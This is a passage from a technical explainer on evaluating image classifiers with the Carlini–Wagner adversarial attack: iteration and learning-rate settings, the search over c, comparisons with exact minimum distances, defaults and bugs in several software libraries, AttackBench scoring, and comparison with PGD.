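|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4×25 | 96.1% | 2.825 | 69.9% | 5.009 |
| | 1×100 | 86.9% | 2.094 | 31.7% | 2.606 |
| | 9×10,000 | 100% | 1.948 | 100% | 2.537 |
| | DDN, 100 | 100% | 1.976 | 100% | 2.601 |
| | DDN, 1,000 | 100% | 1.951 | 100% | 2.535 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4×25 | 99.8% | 0.325 | 98.7% | 0.506 |
| | 1×100 | 99.3% | 0.310 | 95.8% | 0.416 |
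| | 9×10,000 | 100% | 0.280 | 100% | 0.391 |
| | DDN, 100 | 100% | 0.293 | 100% | 0.417 |
| | DDN, 1,000 | 100% | 0.287 | 100% | 0.405 |
| ImageNet | 4×25 | 99.1% | 4.283 | 80.6% | 8.734 |
| | 1×100 | 96.7% | 1.772 | 66.2% | 2.300 |
| | 9×10,000 | 100% | 0.96 | 100% | 2.22 |
| | DDN, 100 | 99.98% | 1.026 | 99.5% | 1.707 |
| | DDN, 1,000 | 100% | 0.844 | 100% | 1.224 |

With one search step, every image gets the same c. On MNIST the tuned value was 1, so a target that needs a higher c fails no matter how many iterations the attack runs. Four search steps starting from 1 can raise c to 1,000, which explains why four steps of 25 iterations each succeeded on more than twice as many of the hardest MNIST targets. They still failed on 30% of them. The best values of c that the same researchers found on MNIST went no higher than 32, so those failures probably happened because 25 iterations were too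 few, not because c was too low.

The 4×25 setting succeeds more often but finds larger perturbations, because each run is short and has to take big steps. The targeted means exaggerate this difference, since the 2.606 for 1×100 on the hardest MNIST targets averages only the 31.7% of attacks that succeeded, which were presumably the easier ones. The untargeted results are a fairer comparison because both settings succeeded almost every time. The untargeted mean for 1×100 was 8% smaller than for 4×25 on MNIST, 10% smaller on CIFAR-10 and 38% smaller on ImageNet. However, the CIFAR-10 median was larger for 1×100 (0.162) than for 4×25 (0.154).

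DDN succeeded on all of the hardest MNIST targets with 100 iterations, at a mean distance within 3% of the long search. A hundred gradients can therefore be enough for the task itself, but not for a search over c as well.

### Learning rate, early abort and restarts

The number of iterations needed depends on the learning rate. On MNIST, the tanh variable w of a black pixel has to rise by about 6.5 before the pixel's brightness reaches 0.1. If Adam moves w by roughly the learning rate per iteration, this takes about 650 iterations at 0.01 (the value in Carlini's code), 65 at 0.1 and 13 at 0.5. It can take fewer at 0.01, because the pixel's gradient grows as it brightens and Adam speeds up. These estimates fit the tuning results for small budgets, where the best learning rate on MNIST was 0.1 for runs of 100 iterations and 0.5 for runs of 25.

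Colour photographs have the opposite problem, because the first iteration changes them too much. Adam's first iteration moves every coordinate of w by almost exactly the learning rate. At a rate of 0.01, that changes a mid-grey value by 0.005. If all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image were mid-grey, the first iteration would produce an L2 distance of 0.28, nearly twice the mean that the long search found. For the 268,203 values of an ImageNet photograph, the distance would be 2.6, more than five times the long search's mean of 0.469. The attack must then use its remaining iterations to shrink the perturbation.

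The tuning chose a learning rate of 0.01 for both small budgets, 4×25 and 1×100, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. That was the lowest rate on the list, and a lower one might have done better, so these results may understate what the attack can do with 100 iterations.

Early abort explains why the attack computes fewer gradients than its nominal limits allow. Nine runs of 10,000 iterations would take 90,000 gradients, but the attack used 36,009 on CIFAR-10. This total matches nine runs that each stopped one iteration after a multiple of 1,000, when the program checks for progress. On ImageNet, the attack used an average of 2,368 iterations per search step.

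Early abort also cut short the runs with small budgets. On ImageNet, 1×100 stopped after 48 gradients on average, while DDN used all of its 100, so the two did not have equal budgets. An image that jumps back and forth across the boundary can easily trigger early abort, because its objective may be higher at one check than at the previous one, and in a batch the program stops all images together. Anyone who compares attacks at a fixed number of iterations should therefore turn early abort off, or at least compare the number of gradients each attack used.

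Restarts multiply the computation. Five starting points with nine search steps of 1,000 iterations require 45,000 gradients, about as many as the long MNIST search. An early version of Carlini and Wagner's paper reported a 12% gain from random starts, about as much as the MNIST attack gained when the search increased from one step of 100 iterations to nine steps of 10,000.

### Thirty-five hours on ImageNet

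On ImageNet, the Carlini–Wagner attack found larger perturbations on average than DDN and DeepFool, even after 35 hours of computation. Its mean distance was 0.469, while DDN reached 0.383 in ten minutes and 0.362 in under two hours. DeepFool's mean was 0.380, although it failed on 1.5% of the images. DeepFool's median, which counts those failures, was a third lower than the Carlini–Wagner attack's, so the 35-hour search ended well above the true minimum on many images.

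DDN's win over the Carlini–Wagner attack is more striking because Rony and colleagues rounded DDN's images to the 256 brightness levels of an ordinary image file in every iteration. They mention no such rounding for the other attacks. This is a real handicap on ImageNet, where the perturbations are so small that rounding can erase them.

The learning rate and early abort are both plausible causes of the poor result. If the steps are too large for the distances involved, the objective fluctuates, which triggers early abort before the perturbation has finished shrinking. Rony and colleagues did not test this explanation, but a run with a learning rate of 0.001 and no early abort would test it.

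The targeted ImageNet results are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. DDN's mean of 0.844 is below the 0.96 for 9×10,000, but the 0.96 comes from Carlini and Wagner's original paper, which used a different sample of photographs and rounded the images.

### A defended network on which the attack fell short

A long search can also overestimate robustness on small images. Rony and colleagues ran the Carlini–Wagner attack at 9×10,000, DeepFool, and DDN with 1,000 iterations on MNIST networks, and kept the smallest perturbation any attack found for each image. The table shows the share of images still classified correctly at an L2 distance of 1.5. Both defended networks were adversarially trained, one with Mądry and colleagues' method and the other with DDN.

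| MNIST network | 9×10,000 | DDN | DeepFool | Best of the three per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 42.1% | 45.2% | 81.8% | 40.8% |
| Trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues | 73.0% | 69.9% | 93.1% | 67.3% |
| Trained with DDN | 88.0% | 87.6% | 92.7% | 87.2% |

On the defended network of Mądry and colleagues, the attack alone overstated robust accuracy by at least 5.7 percentage points. Its mean distance was 2.08, 23% larger than the pooled mean of 1.69. On the undefended network, its mean distance was 1.3% larger than the pooled mean. A single attack's error can therefore differ between models, which here biased the comparison in favour of the defended network.

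The attack succeeded on every image, so the search over c did not run out of steps, and the shortfall must come from where gradient descent settled. DDN also missed closer examples. It failed outright on 0.4% of the images, but pooling lowered its figure by 2.6 points. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, the attack came much closer to the pool. At a distance of 0.5, its figure was 57.1% and the pool's was 56.1%.

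### Comparisons with exact minimum distances

A pool of attacks can show that a distance is too large, but showing that it is the smallest takes a proof. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017), Carlini, Katz and colleagues used Reluplex, a solver for networks built from ReLU units that either proves no adversarial example exists within a given distance of an image or returns one. They started from an adversarial example found by the Carlini–Wagner attack and ran a binary search over the distance until they knew the minimum to within 0.001.

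Their MNIST network had three layers of 24 neurons, about 20,000 weights and 97% accuracy. They ran L∞ and L1 versions of the attack on ten images, targeting all nine wrong classes for each, and repeated the experiment on an adversarially trained copy of the network. (The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes.) Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) made a similar comparison for L∞ in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, using 100 images with random targets on MNIST networks with 20 neurons per layer.

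| Study and network | Norm | Attack's mean distance | True mean minimum | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini, Katz and colleagues, standard | L∞ | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Carlini, Katz and colleagues, adversarially trained | L∞ | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Carlini, Katz and colleagues, adversarially trained | L1 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |
| Weng and colleagues, two layers | L∞ | 0.0806 | 0.0777 | 3.8% |
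| Weng and colleagues, three layers | L∞ | 0.0811 | 0.0682 | 18.9% |

The first three gaps are averages of each attack's percentage gap, and the last two compare the mean distances. The L1 gap is 6.3%, although the two means differ by only about 1%, because the relative errors were larger where the distances were small.

The first three rows also leave out the cases that Reluplex could not finish. On the standard network, it finished only 38 of 90 L∞ cases, mostly those with small distances. It finished six L1 cases, too few to include in the table.

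The errors were more uneven than the averages suggest. Carlini, Katz and colleagues found many cases in which the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the distance the attack found. If the attack did badly on an image for one target, it often did badly on the same image for others. For the digit 9 on the adversarially trained network, the true L∞ minima were between 21% and 47% smaller than the attack's distances.

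The attack missed the true minimum because gradient descent got stuck in local minima. When the researchers first moved the image slightly towards the known solution, gradient descent found it. Moving the image in random directions first did not help much. Carlini and Wagner, by contrast, had reported a 12% gain from random starts, but on larger networks. The L∞ version may add to the error because it lowers its ceiling on the perturbation by 10% at a time.

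Despite these gaps, the attack compared the two networks correctly. On the 35 L∞ cases that Reluplex finished for both, adversarial training raised the true mean minimum from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2, and the attack's distances from 0.042 to 0.18, a factor of 4.3. An overestimate of the same proportion on both models cancels out of the ratio, though the MNIST results of Rony and colleagues show that an evaluator cannot assume the proportions match.

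### What is known about the L2 version

None of these exact comparisons uses the L2 version, but Weng and colleagues also computed proven lower bounds for L2. On the two-layer network with 20 neurons per layer, the mean lower bound was 0.918 and the attack's mean distance was 1.196, so the attack's mean was at most 30% above the true mean minimum. With three layers, the figures were 0.710 and 1.226, so it was at most 73% above. The bounds are too loose to be useful for networks with 1,024 neurons per layer. With two such layers, the lower bound was 0.752 and the attack's distance was 1.878, so the attack's distance could be anywhere from equal to the true minimum to 2.5 times as large.

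For ImageNet networks, there are only estimates of the true minimum. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the CLEVER score, which estimates a lower bound on the minimum by sampling gradients near an image. On three networks, with 100 images and random targets, the L2 attack's distance was only slightly above the score for most images, and the paper concludes that the attack is near-optimal. But the score is not a proven bound, and it can exceed the distance of an adversarial example already found. On the two small networks in the table above, the L∞ score was about 45% below the true minimum. A small gap between the score and the attack's distance is therefore encouraging, but it does not rule out the large errors found with DDN and DeepFool on ImageNet.

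### Larger exact comparisons

*Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) reports a much larger L∞ comparison, on networks with about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters. It covers more than 2,200 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, with three architectures and three training methods per dataset. The experimenters ran six attacks, including Carlini–Wagner and PGD, plus a random-noise test, and kept the closest adversarial example for each image. They then computed the exact minimum with MIPVerify, a mixed-integer programming solver.

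The pool's mean distance was 4.1% above the minimum on MNIST and 2.2% above on CIFAR-10. The gap was smaller than one brightness level for 80% of the MNIST images and 98% of the CIFAR-10 images. A single attack can at best equal the pool on any image. The figures exclude the 12% of MNIST and 16% of CIFAR-10 examples for which the solver did not reach a proven optimum, and those may be harder for attacks as well.

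Heavier attack settings hardly reduced the gap to the true minimum. A faster set of parameters gave gaps of 4.7% and 2.0%. It took eight hours on one desktop computer, while the full experiment with the solver used about 45,000 processor-core hours. The choice of attacks mattered more than their number. In both settings, a linear fit between the attack distances and the true minima explained about 99% of the variation. An evaluator could use such a fit to correct the overestimate, but only for networks like those used to produce it.

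Network size limits all of this work. The same paper proves that deciding whether an L∞ adversarial example exists within a given distance is NP-complete for ReLU classifiers, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. Solvers have still improved. In *Verifying Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng and Tedrake (2017) cut the median time of two to three days for a network the size of Carlini and Katz's by one to two orders of magnitude. A later version of their work handled a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 units, partly because robust training had left most of those units in a fixed state near each image.

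Tjeng and Tedrake compared their exact results with PGD, not with the Carlini–Wagner attack. On one MNIST network with an L∞ budget of 0.4, PGD produced an error rate of 39.2%, while the true rate was 49.0%. PGD failed most often when an image's minimum distance was close to the budget. Their solver also supports the L2 norm, so it could provide an exact test of the L2 attack.

### How to check that a search has converged

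No fixed budget suits every network, so an evaluator has to test whether a given one is enough. The simplest test is to double the iteration limit, for example from 1,000 to 2,000, and compare the distances image by image, since a stable mean can hide large changes on a few images. Early abort should be off for this test, because doubling the limit also doubles the interval between progress checks. If robust accuracy changes at any ε of interest, the limit needs doubling again.

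Plotting the smallest distance found so far against the number of iterations gives more information than the two end points alone. The plot should cover the slowest images, for instance by showing the 90th percentile as well as the median. If the curve is still falling at the end, the runs are too short. If it flattens early, the attack may have converged, or the learning rate may be too large for further progress, so it is worth repeating the attack with a tenth of the learning rate and more iterations. Even if the curve stays flat in every run, the attack may have found only a local minimum.

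The final bounds on c show whether the search covered the right range. The evaluator needs them for every input, because a batch average would conceal the exceptions:

| Largest failing c | Smallest successful c | Interpretation | Next run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | None | c was still too low, or the runs were too short | More search steps or a higher c₀, then more iterations |
| None | Present | Every c succeeded, so a lower one might work better | A lower c₀ |
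| Present | Present, several times larger | The search found the range but hardly refined c | More search steps |
| Present | Present, close to the failing value | c is settled for this iteration limit | Double the iterations |

All of these runs produce valid adversarial examples, so the evaluator should keep the smallest perturbation found for each input in any run. Suppose one run finds distances of 1.2 and 2.0 for two images, and a longer run finds 1.5 and 1.4. The longer run has the better mean, 1.45 against 1.6, but keeping the smaller distance for each image lowers the mean to 1.3. A longer run can do worse on an individual image because a different outcome at one search step changes which values of c the search tries next. The evaluator should compute the final distances and labels from the saved images after rounding, not from the optimiser's internal values.

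An implementation can also be tested on cases where the true minimum is known. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* provides UG100, a dataset of adversarial examples from its attacks and from the exact solver, so that others can compare a new L∞ attack with the true minimum. For the L2 version, a linear classifier provides a small-scale test. The minimum distance for each target is the original class's initial lead over the target divided by the length of that lead's gradient, as long as no pixel reaches its limit and no third class overtakes the target. An attack that misses this value by more than a few per cent has a fault in its settings or its code.

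## Which settings do software libraries and recent papers use?

The L2 attack's default number of iterations per image can be 50 or 90,000, depending on the software library. When the search keeps failing, the largest c it tries ranges from 1 to 100,000 across libraries. Several libraries also change the algorithm, and one does not search over c at all.

### Defaults in seven programs

Carlini's own program runs nine search steps of 10,000 iterations each. Foolbox and AdverTorch, the library that contains Royal Bank of Canada's translation, have the same settings. MindArmour, a security library for Huawei's MindSpore framework, runs five search steps of 1,000 iterations, according to MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.adv_robustness.attacks.carlini_wagner* (2019). Perceptron Robustness Benchmark's *carlini wagner* has the same defaults as MindArmour. Two PyTorch libraries, ARES and Torchattacks,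 use far fewer iterations.

| Program | Version or date | Search steps × iterations | Total iterations | Learning rate | First c | Largest c | Early abort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini | 2016 | 9 × 10,000 | 90,000 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 100,000 | off in a modified copy |
| AdverTorch (Royal Bank of Canada) | 0.2.4 | 9 × 10,000 | 90,000 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 100,000 | on |
| Foolbox | undated | 9 × 10,000 | 90,000 | 0.01 | 0.001 | (100,000) | on |
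| MindArmour (MindSpore) | 2019 | 5 × 1,000 | 5,000 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 100 | on |
| Perceptron Robustness Benchmark | undated | 5 × 1,000 | 5,000 | 0.005 | 0.01 | (100) | on |
| ARES | undated | 4 × 200 | 800 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 10 | none |
| Torchattacks | undated | 1 × 50 | 50 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 | on |

The "largest c" column gives the value of c that the search reaches if every step fails. AdverTorch, MindArmour, ARES and Carlini's program all multiply c by 10 after a failed step. The values in brackets are based on the assumption that the other two programs that search for c do the same. According to MindSpore's documentation, MindArmour 2.0 uses the same number of search steps, number of iterations and learning rate as the 2019 code.

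Carlini's program runs fewer search steps than the 20 he and Wagner used to compare loss functions in their paper. The extra steps usually only refine c, which changes the result little, but "the settings of Carlini and Wagner" in a later paper could refer to either the program's 90,000 iterations or the original paper's 200,000.

In Carlini's program, early abort ends a run that has stopped improving. Copies of the program differ in whether it is on. It is off in a modified copy, recognisable by an extra setting called beta, while Rony and colleagues had it on when they ran the attack with Carlini and Wagner's settings. Foolbox's documentation describes early abort differently, as ending a run once it has found an adversarial example. If Foolbox's code matches its documentation, each run stops at its first success without going on to shrink the perturbation, so users should check the installed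 version or turn the option off.

### A model that needs c = 200

Suppose an image has a threshold of 200, for instance because the network's logits are small. With its default settings, MindArmour tries 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100, fails each time and returns the original image. An evaluator would then count the image as robust at every ε.

With Carlini's settings, the search fails at every c it tries up to 100, which it reaches at the sixth step, then succeeds at 1,000 and ends at 325. MindArmour needs only one more search step to find the same adversarial example. With ten or more steps, however, its code for the last step compares a list of bounds with a single number, which stops the program with an error if the batch holds more than one image. Using fewer than ten steps avoids this error.

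Thresholds this high can arise from an ordinary choice of pixel range. AdverTorch and MindArmour let the user set the range and measure distance in the same units, so switching from 0–1 to 0–255 multiplies every threshold by about 65,000. An image with a threshold of 1.5 on the 0–1 scale then needs a c of about 97,500. AdverTorch reaches that value only at its ninth and last search step. MindArmour stops at 100, which is equivalent to 0.0015 on the 0–1 scale. Carlini and Wagner's attack rarely succeeded when c was below 0.1 on that scale. Perceptron Robustness Benchmark avoids the problem by normalising the squared distance by the pixel range.

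### Changes to the algorithm

Two programs with the same settings can still give different results. MindArmour has an option called "fast", on by default, that ends the attack as soon as every image in the batch has an adversarial example. With a single image, the attack returns the first adversarial example it finds and never refines c. In a batch, the attack keeps improving an easy image's adversarial example until the hardest image has one, so the easy image's final distance depends on the other images in the batch. Turning "fast" off fixes both problems.

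The example in MindSpore's documentation has another risk because it attacks a network that ends in a softmax. The margin loss then compares probabilities instead of logits, and this version (f₂) often failed in Carlini and Wagner's test.

ARES never bisects the constant c, because after each search step its code checks whether the best adversarial image is assigned the correct label. An adversarial image fails this check by definition, so the code treats every step as a failure and always tries 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10. It still keeps the closest adversarial example from the four runs, which reduces the effect of this error. The learning rate of 0.2 is a bigger concern for photographs, because the first iteration changes a mid-grey value by about 0.1, or 25 brightness levels, and the remaining 199 iterations have to undo most of that change.

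A sign error in the same code affects untargeted attacks when the confidence κ is above its default of 0. Before testing for success, the program subtracts κ from the correct class's logit, whereas Carlini's program adds it. An image therefore counts as adversarial even if the network still classifies it correctly, as long as the correct class's logit exceeds the next highest by less than κ. If the original image meets this condition, the attack returns it unchanged.

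Torchattacks performs one run at a fixed c, and its documentation says that the binary search for c is "NOT IMPLEMENTED" because it takes too long. An undated copy of the Torchattacks introduction has an example labelled as a binary search, but the code only combines a run at c = 0.1 with one at c = 1. These two runs of 1,000 iterations each are a much stronger attack than the default single run of 50.

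Two details of the Torchattacks code can make a model look robust for reasons unrelated to its decision boundaries:

- **Black and white pixels cannot move.** Torchattacks omits the slight shift towards grey in Carlini's program, so w is infinite for a pixel of exactly 0 or 1 and its gradient is zero. On MNIST, that freezes most of the image.
- **Negative logits count as zero.** To find the strongest competitor, the code multiplies the correct class's logit by zero and takes the largest number in the list, which is therefore never negative. It reads the correct class's logit in a similar way. If the correct class has a logit of −1 and all others have −2, both scores become zero, the loss is zero, and the attack stops pushing although the label is still correct.

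The second fault disables the attack on a network that outputs log-probabilities. These are never positive, so the loss is zero from the start and every image comes back unchanged. Carlini's program would work normally on the same network, because differences between log-probabilities equal differences between logits.

### AttackBench: comparing implementations under one budget

In *AttackBench*, Cinà and colleagues test such programs unmodified. A counter around the model records every forward pass (computing the logits) and every backward pass (computing the gradient), and the benchmark stops an attack after 2,000 passes on an image. It then takes the closest adversarial example from the whole run, even if the program would have returned a later, worse one. The team also found five programming errors in the attacks' code while running attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models.

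Counting passes is fairer than counting iterations, because some implementations use more passes per iteration. Carlini's program takes two passes per iteration, so the budget of 2,000 passes allows 1,000 iterations. MindSpore's version computes a separate gradient for every class at every iteration, although the loss needs only two. With ten classes, each iteration takes at least eleven passes, so the same budget allows at most 181 iterations.

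With default settings and a cap of 2,000 passes, Carlini's program would reach the cap a tenth of the way through its first search step, with c still at 0.001. ARES would finish all four of its search steps, and Torchattacks would use only 5% of the passes. To test the search over c under this cap, an evaluator would have to shorten the runs, for example to nine search steps of 111 iterations each.

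The benchmark ranks attacks by a score called optimality. For each image, Cinà and colleagues take the smallest distance that any attack in the benchmark found. They plot robust accuracy against ε for this pool of attacks and for the attack under test, and compare the areas under the two curves:

ξ = (ρ · ε₀ − A) / (ρ · ε₀ − A*)

Here ρ is the model's accuracy on unmodified images, and ε₀ is the smallest ε at which the pool brings robust accuracy to zero. A and A* are the areas under the attack's curve and the pool's curve, from 0 to ε₀. An attack scores 1 if it matches the pool on every image and 0 if it finds nothing within ε₀. Attacks are ranked by their global score, which is the average of this local score over several models.

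For a small example, take a model that classifies two images correctly:

| | Distance, first image | Distance, second image | Area up to ε₀ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.50 |
| Attack | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.75 |

The attack scores (2 − 1.75) / (2 − 1.5) = 0.5. Its distance of 2.5 on the second image counts as 2 because the area ends at ε₀, and a complete failure on that image would also have counted as 2. An attack therefore cannot improve its score by failing on hard images, which it could do if the evaluator averaged only the successes.

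The score is sensitive to the most robust image in the test set. Suppose a third image has a distance of 10 for both the pool and the attack. ε₀ then rises to 10, and the score rises from 0.5 to 0.94, although the attack does no better on the first two images. Scores are therefore comparable between attacks on the same model and images, but a score of 0.94 does not mean that distances are within 6% of the best. The pool itself consists of attacks, so even a score of 1 does not prove that the distances are minimal.

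### Search steps as a measure of strength

Chen and Zhao (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, use the number of search steps as if it set the size of the perturbation. They study classifiers in which a neural network recognises attributes such as colour and shape, and a probabilistic model then infers the class from them. They propose a version that tolerates some wrongly recognised attributes, and test it with PGD under L∞ and L2 and with what they call a "2-norm-bounded CW attack".

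One paper runs the Carlini–Wagner attack with a learning rate of 0.01 and ten iterations per search step. It varies the attack's strength by changing the number of search steps, using 3, 5, 7, 9 or 11 on two datasets of joined MNIST digits and 1 to 5 on synthetic faces. It then measures the L2 distance and plots accuracy against it as a norm bound. The paper doesn't give the starting value of c. It names Torchattacks as its software, but that library's documented version of the attack has no search over c, so readers can't tell which code produced the results.

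The number of search steps controls how many values of c the attack tries. In the linear example, with c starting at 0.001 and runs long enough to converge, the attack finds no adversarial example in three search steps, but reaches the same distance with five, seven, nine or eleven. More search steps can produce the first success on an image, but after that they can only shrink the perturbation or leave it unchanged. A larger ε in PGD, by contrast, permits larger perturbations.

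In Chen and Zhao's setup, the iteration limit restricts the perturbation much more than c does. Adam changes w by about 0.01 per iteration, or 0.1 over ten iterations, and every search step starts again from the original image. For any c, a mid-grey value can therefore change by at most about 0.05, and a black or white one hardly at all. In the first iteration, c has no effect because the distance term has no gradient at the original image and Adam cancels the scale of the loss. Once c is large enough for the loss to dominate the later iterations too, multiplying it by another 10 barely changes the ten iterations.

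These limits make the comparison with L2 PGD hard to interpret. For the five-digit images, Chen and Zhao gave PGD bounds from 3 to 11. If those images measure 28 by 140 pixels in three colours, changing every value by 0.05 gives an L2 distance of 5.4, so the Carlini–Wagner attack could not reach the upper half of that range. Each PGD run also had 50 iterations with steps of a tenth of the bound, so it could travel up to five times the bound in total.

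The results are consistent with a weak Carlini–Wagner attack. On the five-digit images, the original two-part classifier's accuracy fell below 60% under PGD at a bound of 11, while the proposed version's stayed above 80%. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, the proposed version's accuracy stayed close to 100% on all three datasets in this test, and Chen and Zhao conclude that it is robust to that attack. Some of this robustness may be real, because the model can classify an image correctly even after the attack has changed an attribute. Separating the two explanations would require the accuracy on the attacked attribute. Under L∞ PGD, that accuracy fell to nearly zero at large bounds, which makes the PGD results much stronger evidence for the paper's main claim.

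A single long search would have given Chen and Zhao the curve they wanted, because one list of minimum distances is enough to compute robust accuracy at every bound.

Ten iterations is a common setting for PGD, so users may carry it over to the Carlini–Wagner attack. It is the default in Torchattacks, where ten PGD steps of 2/255 can cover two and a half times the default ε of 8/255. In *implementing Carlini-Wagner attack* (2018), a user of the CleverHans library posted a working PGD configuration with ten iterations and an ε of 0.1, and asked for the equivalent Carlini–Wagner parameters. The Carlini–Wagner attack has no equivalent of ε, and its number of iterations is not comparable to PGD's because Adam's learning rate does not scale with a perturbation budget.

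### What a paper should report

To reproduce a result, a reader needs the library and its version, any changes to the code, and six settings: search steps, iterations per search step, learning rate, starting c, κ and early abort. If a paper says only that it used the default settings, the reader needs the version number to look up their values in the old code. The paper should also state the pixel range and the type of output (logits, probabilities or log-probabilities), since either can determine whether the search reaches a working c.

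The paper should also state whether the attack was targeted, how the authors chose the targets, how many starting points they used and whether they rounded the images. It should explain how they counted images on which the attack failed. They can count these as robust at every ε, but they should report how many there were and check whether c was still rising when the search ended. Publishing the distance for each image lets others compute robust accuracy at any ε and combine the results with those of other attacks.

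A complete description can be as short as this one, for an imaginary experiment: "We ran the untargeted L2 attack from AdverTorch 0.2.4 on logits, with pixels from 0 to 1, nine search steps of 1,000 iterations, a learning rate of 0.01, a starting c of 0.01, κ = 0, early abort off and one starting point. It succeeded on 998 of 1,000 images. c reached 1,000,000 for the other two, which we count as robust."

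### A starting configuration

The settings in that example are a reasonable first choice for small images:

| Setting | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Search steps | 9 | The search can reach c = 1,000,000, and fewer than ten steps avoids the special rule for the last one |
| Starting c | 0.01 | An image that needs c = 32 succeeds at the fifth step, which leaves four to refine c |
| Iterations per search step | 1,000 | Most of Carlini and Wagner's runs came close to their final result by then |
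| Learning rate | 0.01 | A black pixel needs roughly 650 iterations at this rate to reach a brightness of 0.1 |
| κ | 0 | A positive κ asks for more than a change of label and enlarges the perturbation |
| Early abort | off | One image in a batch cannot end the run for the others |

This search takes 9,000 iterations per image, a tenth of the limit in Carlini's program. The evaluator should then double the iterations to check that the distances have stopped changing. For large photographs, a second search at a learning rate of 0.001 is worth the extra computation, but on MNIST a search at that rate would need several thousand iterations.

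In AdverTorch, the configuration requires changing three defaults: `max_iterations=1000`, `initial_const=0.01` and `abort_early=False`.

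## How does the attack compare with projected gradient descent?

Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches for an adversarial example within a chosen perturbation size ε, while the Carlini–Wagner attack estimates the distance to the nearest one. PGD needs far fewer gradients if only one ε matters, and its update rule suits the L∞ norm. The Carlini–Wagner attack suits L2, and a single search gives results for every ε. Published comparisons rarely show which attack is stronger, because they often use PGD under L∞ and the Carlini–Wagner attack under L2. Others use the name "CW" for PGD with the margin loss, which is a different attack from the one Carlini and Wagner designed.

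### How PGD works

Under the L∞ norm, with a budget ε and a step size α, Mądry and colleagues run PGD as follows:

1. Start from a random point at which no pixel differs from the original by more than ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss, usually cross-entropy for the correct class, and move every pixel by α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Project the image back into the allowed region. Any pixel that has moved by more than ε returns to the limit, and every pixel stays between 0 and 1.
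4. Repeat the gradient step and the projection for a fixed number of iterations.

In symbols, one iteration is

x′ ← Π(x′ + α · sign(∇L(x′, y)))

where Π is the projection. Under L2, PGD follows the gradient divided by its length, and the projection shortens any perturbation longer than ε. A restart repeats the run from another random point, and the attack succeeds if any of the runs does.

The table shows PGD on the toy image (0.3, 0.5, 0.5, 0.7), with ε = 0.15 and α = 0.1. The correct label is "bottom".

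| Iteration | Perturbation δ | Lead of "top" over "bottom" |
|---|---|---|
| Random start | (0.05, −0.10, 0.02, 0.12) | −1.18 |
| 1 | (0.15, 0, −0.08, 0.02) | −0.38 |
| 2 | (0.15, 0.10, −0.15, −0.08) | 0.16 |
| 3 | (0.15, 0.15, −0.15, −0.15) | 0.40 |

The random start happens to move the image away from the boundary. In the second iteration, the gradient step takes the first pixel's change to 0.25, and the projection cuts it back to 0.15. The label has changed by then, but PGD goes on until it has used the whole budget.

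PGD has no distance term in its loss, so it needs no constant c. It also has no tanh substitution, so a black pixel changes as fast as a grey one and can reach a brightness of 0.1 in ten iterations with α = 0.01.

More iterations and restarts still strengthen projected gradient descent. On their adversarially trained MNIST network at ε = 0.3, Mądry and colleagues measured an accuracy of 93.2% with one run of 40 iterations. Accuracy fell to 91.8% with 100 iterations, 90.4% with 20 restarts of 40 iterations, and 89.3% with 20 restarts of 100. Their step size was 0.01, so changing a pixel's perturbation from −0.3 to +0.3 takes 60 iterations, more than a 40-iteration run allows.

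### From distances to robust accuracy, and back

Suppose the Carlini–Wagner attack finds adversarial examples at distances of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.3 for five correctly classified images. With a perturbation budget of ε = 0.5, three of the distances exceed the budget, so robust accuracy is 60%. At ε = 1, only one does, so robust accuracy is 20%. Images that the model misclassifies without any attack count as distance zero.

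PGD at ε = 0.5 would ideally find adversarial examples for the first two images and fail on the other three. The evaluator could not tell that one of those three needs a perturbation of 0.6 and another needs 1.3. According to *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), reporting accuracy under a PGD attack beside ordinary accuracy has become standard. Cinà and colleagues object that a success rate at one ε cannot be compared directly with a median distance, so AttackBench compares whole curves.

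The same conversion allows a minimum-norm attack to be compared with fixed-budget attacks. *σ-zero* (2024) introduces an attack that minimises the number of changed features. For the comparison, it discards every perturbation that changes more than k features and counts the rest as successes. It also uses k to stop the search early, which saves gradient computations but means the search no longer finds minimum distances below k.

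Many papers still report the two attacks in different units. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) runs PGD on MNIST at every ε from 0 to 0.4 in steps of 0.01 and plots the accuracy, but gives only a mean L2 distance for the Carlini–Wagner attack. Sorting the individual distances would produce an accuracy curve for that attack too, without running it again.

The two curves would still have different horizontal axes, because an L2 distance only loosely constrains the L∞ distance. On CIFAR-10, a perturbation within an L∞ budget of 8/255 can have an L2 length of up to 1.74. A perturbation with an L2 length of 0.5 can change a single value by 0.5 or all 3,072 values by 0.009 each. An evaluator can measure the L∞ size of an adversarial example that the L2 attack found, but the attack does not minimize it.

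### A binary search over ε

PGD can also produce a distance for each image if a binary search chooses ε. Carlini and colleagues recommend this because it takes less computation than attacking every image at every value of ε. The search starts with the interval [0, 2], and each round runs PGD at the midpoint, then keeps the lower half if the attack succeeds or the upper half if it fails. At 100 iterations per round, eight rounds use 800 gradients and narrow the interval to a width of 2/2⁸, or about 0.008.

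For an image with a minimum distance of 0.6, a perfect attack would give this trace:

| Round | ε | Result | Remaining interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | succeeds | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | fails | 0.5 to 1 |
| 3 | 0.75 | succeeds | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.625 | succeeds | 0.5 to 0.625 |
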